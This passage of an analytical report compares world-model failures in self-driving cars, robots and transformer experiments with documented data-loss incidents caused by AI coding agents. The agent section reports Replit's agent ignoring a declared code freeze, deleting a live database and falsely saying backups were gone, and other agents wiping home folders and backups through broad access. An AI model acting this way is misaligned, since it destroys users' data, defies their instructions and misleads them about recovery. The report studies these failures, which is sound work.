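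Closed lanes are harder because construction sites don't all look alike. Workers may close a lane with cones, signs, vehicles or a combination of them. Crossing a line of cones is sometimes the safest way to avoid a collision, so banning it outright could cause other accidents. The software has to compare the hazards in each case, and a test with last month's closures may not show how it will do that at the next site.

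Replaying the original incidents can't distinguish a patch from a wider repair, since both should pass. Engineers need many scenes that they didn't use to develop the fix, with different layouts, weather and road users. If a car handles 300 independent encounters without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

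A large fleet can collect that many encounters with stopped school buses, but probably not with unexpected floods. For rare situations, a company has to rely more on simulation and closed tracks, where people again design the scenes around what they think might happen. Waymo could make its field evidence much more informative by publishing how many stopped school buses and closed lanes its cars encountered before and after each update, and how many they handled wrongly.

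## Experiments on the world models of foundation models

Researchers can test a foundation model in thousands of situations and change one detail at a time, whereas Waymo can't arrange for its cars to meet thousands of unexpected floods. Such experiments can help explain why a system failed. Its world model may be coarse, it may use a good world model poorly when choosing an action, or its training data may not have covered the situation. These explanations overlap, because missing data often make a model coarse, but the problems need different fixes. More examples can fill a gap in the data, but they may do little for a robot that already recognises a pot and still grips it badly.

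### Directions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a compass direction for each intersection along the way. The examples came from a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, but the transformers never received the map itself.

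The researchers made three training sets. One contained 2.9 million shortest routes. Another contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. The last contained 91 million random walks through the city.

All three networks appeared to have learned the streets. Given pairs of places not in their training data, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every next direction they predicted was legal. A simple readout of each network's internal activity identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

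But a system can score well on legal next steps with little information about its environment. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

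They therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination allow exactly the same directions afterwards, and a "compression" test measures how often the network treats such routes alike. When two routes end at different corners, some series of directions will work from one but not the other. "Distinction recall" is the share of these real differences that the network detects, and "distinction precision" is the share of the differences it detects that are real.

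| Training routes | Legal next direction | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The researchers also drew the street map that each network's directions implied. Their method added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for the directions. Even so, the maps contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips didn't explain the networks' false streets.

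The incoherence mattered when the researchers added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's direction with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without detours, 69% when the chance of a detour at each turn was 1%, 8% when it was 10%, and none when it was 50%.

The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn leaves about 68% of trips (0.99³⁸) with no detour. The network completed almost exactly that share of trips, which suggests it seldom recovered from even one detour.

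A gap in the training data explains much of this, because shortest routes never include getting back from a wrong street. The network trained on random walks had many unusual positions in its training data, and it completed 97% of its trips even when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour. Its larger size can't be the whole reason, because the equally large network trained on altered street lengths completed only 52% when that chance was 1%. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where championship games, like shortest routes, cover only a small part of what is possible. When they forced unusual moves, a network trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly.

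The random-walk network's map was still incoherent, since it failed half of the compression tests. This did little harm until detours became very frequent, perhaps because many of the errors didn't affect which turn to take. The results also don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues described earlier. That theorem applies to agents that can reach a wide range of goals, and the two networks with the worst maps were good at only one kind of trip under one set of conditions.

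These experiments are now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and learned only routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with a network about the same size as the smallest original but with 48 layers instead of 12. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while making the layers wider hardly helped. Tracking a position over many turns takes many sequential steps of calculation, which a deeper network can do more easily. Part of the original networks' weakness therefore came from their design and not from their data. The repeat also avoided trips that needed longer planning than those in training, so that poor planning wouldn't be mistaken for a poor map.

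*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same taxi data to test another remedy, training a network to predict several steps ahead at once. More simply, a current language model given a map file can write and run an ordinary route-finding program, which will handle any detour.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it passed only 21% of compression tests. In these tests, two different sets of clues allow the same seating plans, so the model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 was trained on far more than taxi routes, so broad training alone did not make its answers consistent. The models tested are now several generations old.

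### Orbits and the law behind them

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others asked whether a network that learns to predict the paths of planets also learns the mechanics that produce them.

A network can predict orbits without learning the law behind them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity, and a good description of the curve is enough to predict where a planet will be next month. But Newton's law can also be used to work out what would happen if a star had four times its mass. A planet at the same distance would circle it twice as fast, because the speed of a circular orbit grows with the square root of the star's mass. A network that has only learned to continue familiar curves has no basis for predicting this.

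Newton's law is about forces and masses, but the network consists of learned numbers, so researchers can't simply look for the law inside it. The study instead uses an "inductive bias probe". The researchers fit the trained network to a small artificial dataset consistent with the law, check how it extrapolates to new cases, and repeat this with many datasets. Each dataset is compatible with many extrapolations, so the network's predictions also depend on what it has already learned. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should depend on the quantities that matter in that theory.

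The networks predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new physics tasks. They behaved as if they had learned rules of thumb that worked only for the original task. This is better evidence of a coarse model than the taxi experiment is, because nothing in the training task required the network to represent force, so more orbits of the same kind might not have helped. Still, the probe measures what a network uses when it adapts to a few examples, and a network could represent Newtonian mechanics without using it.

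The result concerns small networks that learned from orbits alone. Current language models can state Newton's law and write a program that simulates a solar system, but these abilities don't show whether they apply such knowledge when they control something physical. Robots provide a more direct test.

### Robots in slightly altered scenes

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. The best models complete nearly all of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the tasks in seven ways without changing what the robot has to achieve. The alterations range from simple visual changes, such as lighting, to changes in the arrangement of the scene and the meaning of the instruction, according to *LoopVLA* (2026).

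The table shows success rates after each change. OpenVLA is an early open-source model, and OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it. MCF-Proto is a newer system from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
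| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Noise in the image | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a similar benchmark, concludes that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and movements rather than an understanding of the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's results partly fit this. An arm that repeats a memorised movement will succeed in front of a new background and fail if it starts from a different position, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 93% with new backgrounds and 32% with new starting positions. But pure repetition should also fail when the objects move, and the model still succeeded 74% of the time when they did. Either it adapted its movements somewhat, or many rearrangements left the important object close to its usual place.

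A good score on reworded instructions is also hard to interpret. If a scene with a bowl and a plate always came with the same task in training, a robot can ignore the instruction and still succeed, however an experimenter phrases it. To test whether the instruction has any effect, the experimenter has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task.

Some of the failures reflect poor use of a good model, so a robot may locate a mug correctly and still miss it. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* attributes many of the failures that occur when the camera or starting pose changes to how the software expresses movements. Suppose the mug stands 10 cm north of the robot's hand. "Move 10 cm north" and "move 10 cm towards the mug" are then the same movement, but if the hand starts on the other side of the mug, only the second command still works. Earlier models learned commands of the first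 kind, with directions fixed to the room. MCF-Proto uses directions that depend on what the camera shows, and it improved most when the camera or starting pose changed.

A comparison between two systems with the same basic design supports this. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents w²VLA, which connects a vision-language model to a small separate network that controls the arm. It scored 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than OTTER, an earlier system that also leaves its vision-language model unchanged and adds a compact controller. The paper attributes the difference to how information from the vision-language model reaches the controller, not to the vision-language model. The controller struggled to adapt its movements when objects were in places outside its training distribution, which the paper attributes to limited data.

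Newer models have closed much of the gap. The best of the fourteen models in that comparison, π0.5, succeeded on 84.6% of the altered tasks, compared with OpenVLA's 15.6% in the original study. Camera changes have been harder to fix, and whether a method helps can depend on the model it is built on. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a method called JAM with a baseline on 1,506 altered tasks, with one attempt at each. When built on Ovis-U1, an image model, JAM succeeded on 71 moved-camera tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 9 on which the baseline succeeded. When it was built on Wan, a video model, those numbers were 31 and 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. With Wan, JAM improved most clearly on tasks with altered starting poses, where it succeeded on 45 that the baseline failed and failed 10 on which the baseline succeeded.

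A success rate after a change also means little without the rate before it. A score of 70% is a severe decline from 98% on the original tasks but a mild one from 75%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore compares each system with its own performance in unaltered scenes.

### Robots that learn to predict the result

A vision-language-action model can choose a movement without predicting its result. World-action models learn to predict how the scene will change as well as to choose the robot's actions.

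*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model of this kind. Its training gives extra weight to prediction errors in whatever responds to the robot's actions, so a misplaced gripper, for example, counts for more than an error in the wallpaper. This applies the idea, from value equivalence theory, that a model should be accurate where accuracy affects the choice of action.

The method helped the robot cope with some changes to its tasks. The robot completed 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones, the best overall result in the comparison. It succeeded 96.2% of the time when its starting pose was changed, 6.5 percentage points more than the next best system, and 91.2% of the time when the instructions were reworded. It did this without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several competitors had.

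The study concludes that the method does not by itself resolve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements, which require reasoning about the whole scene. A model can predict accurately how a cup will move when the gripper pushes it and still get the cup's position wrong from an unfamiliar angle. Its world model then lacks detail about the layout of the scene, and weighting the errors differently doesn't supply that detail.

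The overall advantage was also small. π0.5, which doesn't belong to this family, scored 85.7%, only 2.1 points behind. That score is about a point above its result in the w²VLA comparison, so two evaluations of the same model differed by at least half the lead. Even the best system failed on 12.2% of the altered tasks, almost seven times its 1.8% failure rate on the original ones.

These results don't show what would happen if a robot imagined many candidate actions and chose the one with the best predicted result. That could help the robot avoid mistakes it can foresee, but it would also expose the robot to the optimizer's curse.

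### How well current models control robots

LIBERO's tasks are simple compared with what robots now attempt. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier model, depending on the type of task, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026).

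Some tasks improved far more. The success rate for picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, and for closing the lid of a toolbox from 0% to 93%. Other tasks remained unreliable: the robot untied a ribbon bow in 70% of attempts, hung up a cardigan in 62%, swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% and folded trousers in 40%, although the earlier model had failed every time at all four.

In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, an Apollo 2 humanoid robot picked car parts out of bins and put them in trays in the order the production line needed. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or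 the pace of the line. If 96% is the rate for a single part, the robot would fill a ten-part tray without an error about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ = 66%).

The improvement suggests that missing training data caused many of the earlier failures. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real production line. Google also used its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate thousands of simulated practice runs from images of real scenes. The failures with cloth are harder to classify. A shirt can take countless shapes, and success rates alone don't show whether the model represents them too coarsely or represents them well but controls the fingers badly.

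General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had each model control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They were then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

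The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Forty of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from four tasks it completed in every attempt: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking the robot to a goal. The other models also succeeded in every navigation attempt. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher rack, all the models together got five dishes in, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

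The models may fail at these tasks because they predict poorly how objects will slide and fold when a hand touches them. Holding a plate at the right angle and gathering up loose clothes both require such predictions. Misunderstanding the task doesn't seem to be the cause, since a model that can work out a chess move can also work out that laundry goes in the drum. A lack of precision can't be the only cause either, because fitting a part onto a cart takes precision too. The hands, the camera or the code could also be at fault.

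A test on another simulated platform, RoboColiseum, gives a better clue. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all outscored specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, but did worse than one of them, Paimon, at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One language model that had to lift a cooking pot recognised it but gripped it awkwardly and failed. When the researchers added a hint about where to hold the pot, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands.

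新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, which reports the test, concludes that language models lack physical common sense. It seems likelier that the language model had a good world model but used it poorly. A language model this capable would almost certainly answer correctly if asked how to lift a pot, so it probably had the knowledge and didn't apply it when choosing the grip. Anthropic found something similar when it varied how its models controlled a robot. They mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

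RoboColiseum also removed parts of the control system to see what each contributed. One part was feedback on how far each movement had deviated from the command, which lets the robot check whether its last command worked. Without it, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

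Removing the history of earlier actions also caused failures. The system put a block into a box in all four arrangements tested when it had this history, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four arrangements are too few for a reliable success rate, but the repetition shows how the failure happened. Like Uber's car in Tempe, the robot had lost the record that would have exposed its mistake, in this case the record of its failed attempts.

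Newer models are improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks, puts language models in first and second place, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system gets right at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% by November 2026.

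GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots considerably better than their scores on coding and intelligence tests would predict, so better general ability doesn't fully explain the improvement. Playground thinks the models' developers have begun to train them specifically for robots. If so, earlier models performed worse partly because they lacked training data that the developers are now adding.

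Speed remains a problem even when the robot succeeds. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, attributes the delay between commands to slow reasoning and to internet connections. The delay is usually harmless when a robot is tidying a kitchen, because its surroundings will be much the same when the next command arrives, but a car approaching a pedestrian can't wait for even an accurate prediction.

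## Failure reports from software agents, and how far the comparison with robots goes

A software agent can usually afford to wait, because the files it works on don't change until its next command. Even so, since mid-2025 developers have reported agents that deleted personal folders, customer databases and years of saved work. In some cases the agent was wrong about the state of the computer, much as Amazon's drones were wrong about their own situation when they stopped their propellers in mid-air. In others it ignored an instruction, had access it didn't need, or wrote a faulty command for no clear reason.

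These explanations are harder to tell apart than they were in Tempe, where investigators could look up the path that Uber's software had predicted for the pedestrian. There is no such record for a language model, so in this section an agent's "belief" means whatever would have to be true for its commands to make sense. An incident counts as a world-model failure if a false belief explains it better than the rival explanations.

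### Commands that didn't do what the agent expected

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Gupta asked it to rename the folder he was working in and move the files into a new one. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as though the command had succeeded. It moved the files, listed the old folder, found it empty and reported that stage complete.

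On Windows, moving a file to a name that doesn't exist renames the file. Suppose there is no folder called "new", and an agent moves files A, B and C to "new" one at a time. A becomes a file called "new", B overwrites it, and C overwrites B, so only C remains. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes Gupta's loss the same way, with the moves overwriting all but one file.

Some programmers doubt that account. In frontpage's copy of a Hacker News discussion, one commenter writes that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name in one command, as the agent had tried to do. Another writes that Windows creates the missing folder in that situation, so the files may have landed safely one level up while the agent searched in the wrong place. In its last message, the agent blamed security settings that kept it from searching outside the project folder.

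In either version, the agent was wrong about where the files were. The check it ran could not have revealed this, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another. Excessive permissions don't explain the mistake, since the job required moving files and the agent was following its instructions. A backup would have limited the damage but would not have corrected the agent's mistake.

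A user of Cursor, another coding tool, lost more files in a similar way. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes a script that the agent wrote for bash, a program that interprets typed commands, but ran in zsh, a similar program. Most simple scripts work in both, but the two store the results of a pattern search under different names. The script probably looked for part of each new file name where bash would have stored it, found nothing, and gave many files the same name. The user stresses that the request was straightforward, so the agent probably did not misunderstand it.

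The most widely reported deletions of 2026 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest flagship model that July. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported that the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database to tests he hadn't requested.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated a handful of failure reports. According to his explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the model most commonly tried to change HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

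Sottiaux doesn't explain the mistake further, but it could plausibly have happened because a change to HOME often lasts only for the session in which the agent makes it. If the agent later opened a new session and deleted whatever HOME pointed to, HOME would already have returned to its usual value. The agent would then have acted on an unchecked belief about its surroundings, though it may instead have written the command incorrectly.

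Techzine reports that Sottiaux also said the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. Vaughan goes further, noting that none of the reported deletions happened behind the sandbox. This shows that access determined how much damage the mistake could do, but it doesn't show that sandboxed agents make the mistake less often, because a sandboxed agent that tries to delete the wrong folder is likely to be stopped, and its user then has no lost files to report.

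Other reports of deleted files don't show whether the agent acted on a false belief. In December 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which listed three project folders for deletion followed by "~/", shorthand for the user's home folder. Claude would almost certainly explain that shorthand correctly if asked, so a slip explains the command at least as well as a false belief does. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user recalls asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and losing 700 GB from across the whole drive. The user's description doesn't show whether Codex's commands contained the wrong location or Codex misjudged which files were unnecessary.

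### Out-of-date records and wrong advice

An agent's false belief sometimes comes from a person. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer named Grigorev used an AI agent to clean up duplicate parts of his computer system. A small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real, and it erased the production system. Grigorev got his data back with help from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

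This explanation involves both human error and a faulty world model. The setup mistake gave the automation a wrong record of what existed, much like an old map that still includes a road that has since closed to cars. The agent then took an action that was safe only if the record was right.

An Amazon incident in March 2026 resembles the old map even more closely, but a person took the final action. After press reports linked outages on its shopping site to AI, Amazon acknowledged that an AI tool had inferred inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki and that an engineer had followed it. The company said that this was the only recent outage involving AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of the outages.

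Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. So there may have been more such incidents, although a reference in a draft doesn't establish what caused them.

Amazon treated the wiki case as unrelated to AI because the engineer made the decision. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, replies that stale documents, bad advice and a lack of safeguards are hardly a good defence of the tool. Quinn is right that the tool helped cause the incident, but it wasn't acting as an agent because it didn't choose the action. Its role was closer to that of Waymo's remote assistant in Austin, whose wrong answer sent a car past a school bus.

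### Deletions with several causes

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. It had declared a freeze on changes and repeated its instructions in capital letters eleven times.

Shortly before the deletion, the agent's queries returned no data. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent inferred that something had already cleared the database. The agent then ran a type of command that usually changes a database's structure to match the code. The command would have destroyed no data if the database had been empty, but a faulty query can also return an empty result.

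The deletion is mainly a case of ignored instructions and excessive access. That false belief isn't the best explanation, because the freeze ruled out the command even if the database was empty. SaaStr also hadn't realised that its test version and its live app shared one database, so a test could destroy live data.

The agent's next message is better evidence of a faulty world model. It told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore an earlier version because it had destroyed all the earlier versions. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reports that Lemkin tried anyway and the restoration worked. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that information, the agent made a confident guess that could have led Lemkin to give up on data that still existed.

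In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database and the backups. The founder, Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted both in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* attributes the loss to an error in staging, a test copy of the system, that reached production. The agent's credentials gave it access to both staging and production, and Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data.

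The agent probably predicted that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, its model of the consequences was too coarse, because it left out the live data and every backup. Crane blamed Railway more, for running the command without asking for confirmation. He also reported that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. Narrower credentials, a confirmation step or obedience to the rules could each have prevented the loss, so no single explanation is enough.

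The public accounts of a disputed AWS outage don't show whether a faulty world model caused it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon called the interruption brief and attributed it to a misconfigured role that gave too much access, which it said "could occur with any developer tool". The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. Kiro may have failed to predict the outage, or it may have predicted it and still rated a rebuild as the best option.

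The table sets out the cases in which a false belief played some part, with a check that might have exposed it.

| Incident | Apparent belief | What was true | Possible check | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder held the files | It was missing or elsewhere | List the new folder | Unchecked belief |
| Cursor renaming | The script would behave as in bash | It ran in zsh | Look for duplicates among the new names | Assumed behaviour |
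| GPT-5.6 | HOME pointed to a temporary folder | It pointed to the user's own | Print the setting before deleting | Probably an unchecked belief |
| Grigorev | The live system was a duplicate | Users depended on it | Look for recent activity | Missing fact, from a human mistake |
| Amazon wiki | The wiki was current | It was outdated | Compare it with the running system | Missing fact, but a person acted |
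| Replit, deletion | The database was empty | It held live records | Count the records another way | Ignored instructions, shared database |
| Replit, recovery | No earlier version survived | One did | Try to restore it | Missing fact |
| PocketOS | Only staging would be affected | Production and backups were too | Look up what the volume contained | Coarse consequences, broad access, broken rules |

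### The argument from self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, compared language models with self-driving software in a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Language models guess the next word from patterns in their training data, and driving software makes similar guesses about a scene. Cummings argued that failures of both are hard to predict because nobody can model every possibility, and that neither system understands context as a person would. She thought the stakes differed, because a language model might produce nonsense while a car could kill someone. That difference is smaller now that a language model can issue a command to delete a database.

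Vanlightly, a software engineer, drew a similar conclusion from the Gemini and Replit cases. He calls the problem "internal model drift", in which the agent's picture of the system stops matching the system's real state and later actions build on the error.

The theory described earlier also supports the comparison. It holds that a capable agent's choices encode a model, that this model must leave things out, and that planning favours the actions the model overrates. The argument is sound, but it proves very little about agents in particular, because a human system administrator also has a limited model and sometimes deletes the wrong folder. It gives no failure rate and no way to identify which facts an agent will miss. Uber's engineers had a written list of pedestrian goals, which left out jaywalking, but no one has written such a list for a language model.

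The comparison is more useful if particular kinds of simplification recur in agents, because engineers could then look for them. The incidents support this for four of the five kinds, with different degrees of confidence:

- *Unchecked beliefs* fit the Gemini case well and the GPT-5.6 deletions fairly well. The agent treated an intended result as an actual one, as a car would if it assumed that its brakes had worked on wet leaves.
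- *Missing facts* explain the false claim about Replit's backups, the advice from Amazon's wiki and part of Grigorev's loss. In all three, somebody or some document had the right information, but it didn't reach the software.
- *Assumed behaviour* explains the Cursor renaming. A car expects other road users to follow typical patterns, and this agent expected a program to do so.
- *Coarse consequences* probably contributed to the loss at PocketOS, but the agent's access and the rules it broke make this less certain.

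Language models aren't limited to *closed categories*. A model doesn't have to call an unfamiliar object "other", because it can describe a folder as "probably an old backup, though something wrote to it this morning". It can still choose a wrong description, as may have happened with Grigorev's supposed duplicates, even though it could have expressed the right one. The tools around an agent may also have closed categories. For example, a system that labels every database either "test" or "live" has no correct label for SaaStr's, which was both.

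These cases can't show which kind of failure is most common. Developers publicly report a lost database but probably not a slightly wrong report, so deletions are likely to be over-represented. Most of the published accounts also come from people who had lost data and were guessing at the cause.

### Differences that help agents

A software agent can usually pause to check before it acts. The car in the opening example had to brake within 1.3 seconds of seeing the person at the kerb, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that PocketOS's database had to be deleted within nine seconds. A check also takes little time compared with the work it might save. SaaStr had put more than 100 hours into its app when the agent deleted the database. If losing that work wastes 360,000 seconds and a check takes two, the check saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 180,000 chance of preventing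 the loss.

An agent that has time to check its work may still check the wrong thing. The Gemini agent did check its work, but it listed the old folder. To choose a better check, it would have had to consider that the new folder might not exist. A language model has an advantage over Uber's software in that it can be prompted to question its assumptions, but this helps only if something supplies the prompt.

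Many software actions can also be undone, whereas a car collision can't. Lemkin and Grigorev both recovered their data. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter describes Claude deleting a file by mistake, noticing the error and restoring the file. Claude used the wrong command to restore it, and the recovery worked only because the user had told Claude to save a version after every step.

In the PocketOS case, a single command removed that advantage by deleting both the data and the backups. An agent with a false belief may also be bad at repairing the damage. Vanlightly writes that after reading the Gemini transcript, he wouldn't want such an agent even to attempt a repair, because it might do more harm. Cruise's car in San Francisco made this kind of error when it misjudged where it had hit the woman and then pulled over.

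### Differences that make agents harder to study

An agent's log can record what happened in great detail. Gupta posted what he described as the full conversation, including the commands, and an investigator could in principle replay those commands on a copy of his folder. But the log doesn't contain the agent's predictions, so a reader has to infer them from the commands.

An agent's own explanation of a failure is weak evidence about the cause. Several agents in these incidents produced long confessions, and Replit's wrote that it had "panicked". Commenters in the Hacker News discussion disagree about whether such explanations have any value. One argues that an agent can at least reread the log, and can do so faster than its user. Another suggests inventing a log and asking the agent why it did those things, and predicts that it will supply motives for actions it never took. If it does,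 its explanation of a real failure could be just as fictitious, even when it is plausible. The commands mentioned in a confession can still be checked against the log.

The public record also depends partly on online posts that can disappear. Lemkin complained about the Replit deletion in a series of posts on X, according to The Stack, and ITPro reports that Gupta's post on GitHub has since disappeared. No agency collects recall reports from the makers of coding agents, and nobody publishes how many deletions agents carry out correctly. Without that number, the incidents can't be turned into a failure rate, just as crash reports can't be without mileage.

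Some agent failures have no close counterpart in the robot cases. Replit's agent received a written order to leave everything alone and changed something anyway, which a car's planner doesn't do. If such disobedience turns out to cause most of the damage, a better world model will help less than the robot cases suggest, because an agent can predict a result correctly and still do what its user has forbidden.

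Agents do resemble robotaxis in that thousands of copies have the same faults. The GPT-5.6 reports appeared within days of one another, and Sottiaux traced the most common pattern to a single mistake with HOME. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup for a similar reason. But fixing a shared fault once can protect every user.

### Predictions that could fail

The Gemini and Replit cases are more than a year old, and GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's best model. If the comparison with robots is useful, it should also predict what happens with newer agents. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen so that a result could contradict the predictions.

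- *Most false beliefs will be easy to expose.* Among destructive incidents in 2027 for which someone publishes a complete command log, at least half will involve a false belief that one harmless command would have revealed. If most logs instead show disobedience or unexplained slips, the robot cases are a poor guide to agents.
- *Closed categories will stay rare.* Fewer than one in ten of those incidents will happen because the agent had no suitable category for something. A higher share would mean that an open vocabulary protects agents less than it seems to.
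- *Better models will improve faster at checking than at filling in missing facts.* Researchers could give successive models tasks in which a command fails without an error message, and others in which the only available document is out of date. Failures should fall by a larger factor on the silent commands, because the evidence is there for a careful agent to find. Equal improvement on both would count against the prediction.
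- *Ordinary success rates will conceal differences in recovery.* Among agents that score within two percentage points of each other on normal tasks, some will differ by at least 20 points when an experimenter moves a folder or changes a setting halfway through. The taxi experiment found such a gap between small networks with similar scores on normal routes. If agents with similar scores also recover equally well, that result doesn't carry over.
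- *Serious mistakes will arrive in clusters.* When a new model causes a destructive failure that its maker confirms, at least three unrelated users will report the same mechanism within a month. Isolated failures with different mechanisms would suggest that users' own setups matter more than the model they share.

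## Which robot safeguards have been carried over to foundation-model agents

Developers have adapted at least six robot safeguards for foundation-model agents. The strongest evidence is for checks on facts that software can read directly, such as whether a record has changed or a message has already been sent. Safeguards that need an attentive person or a safe way to stop have transferred less well.

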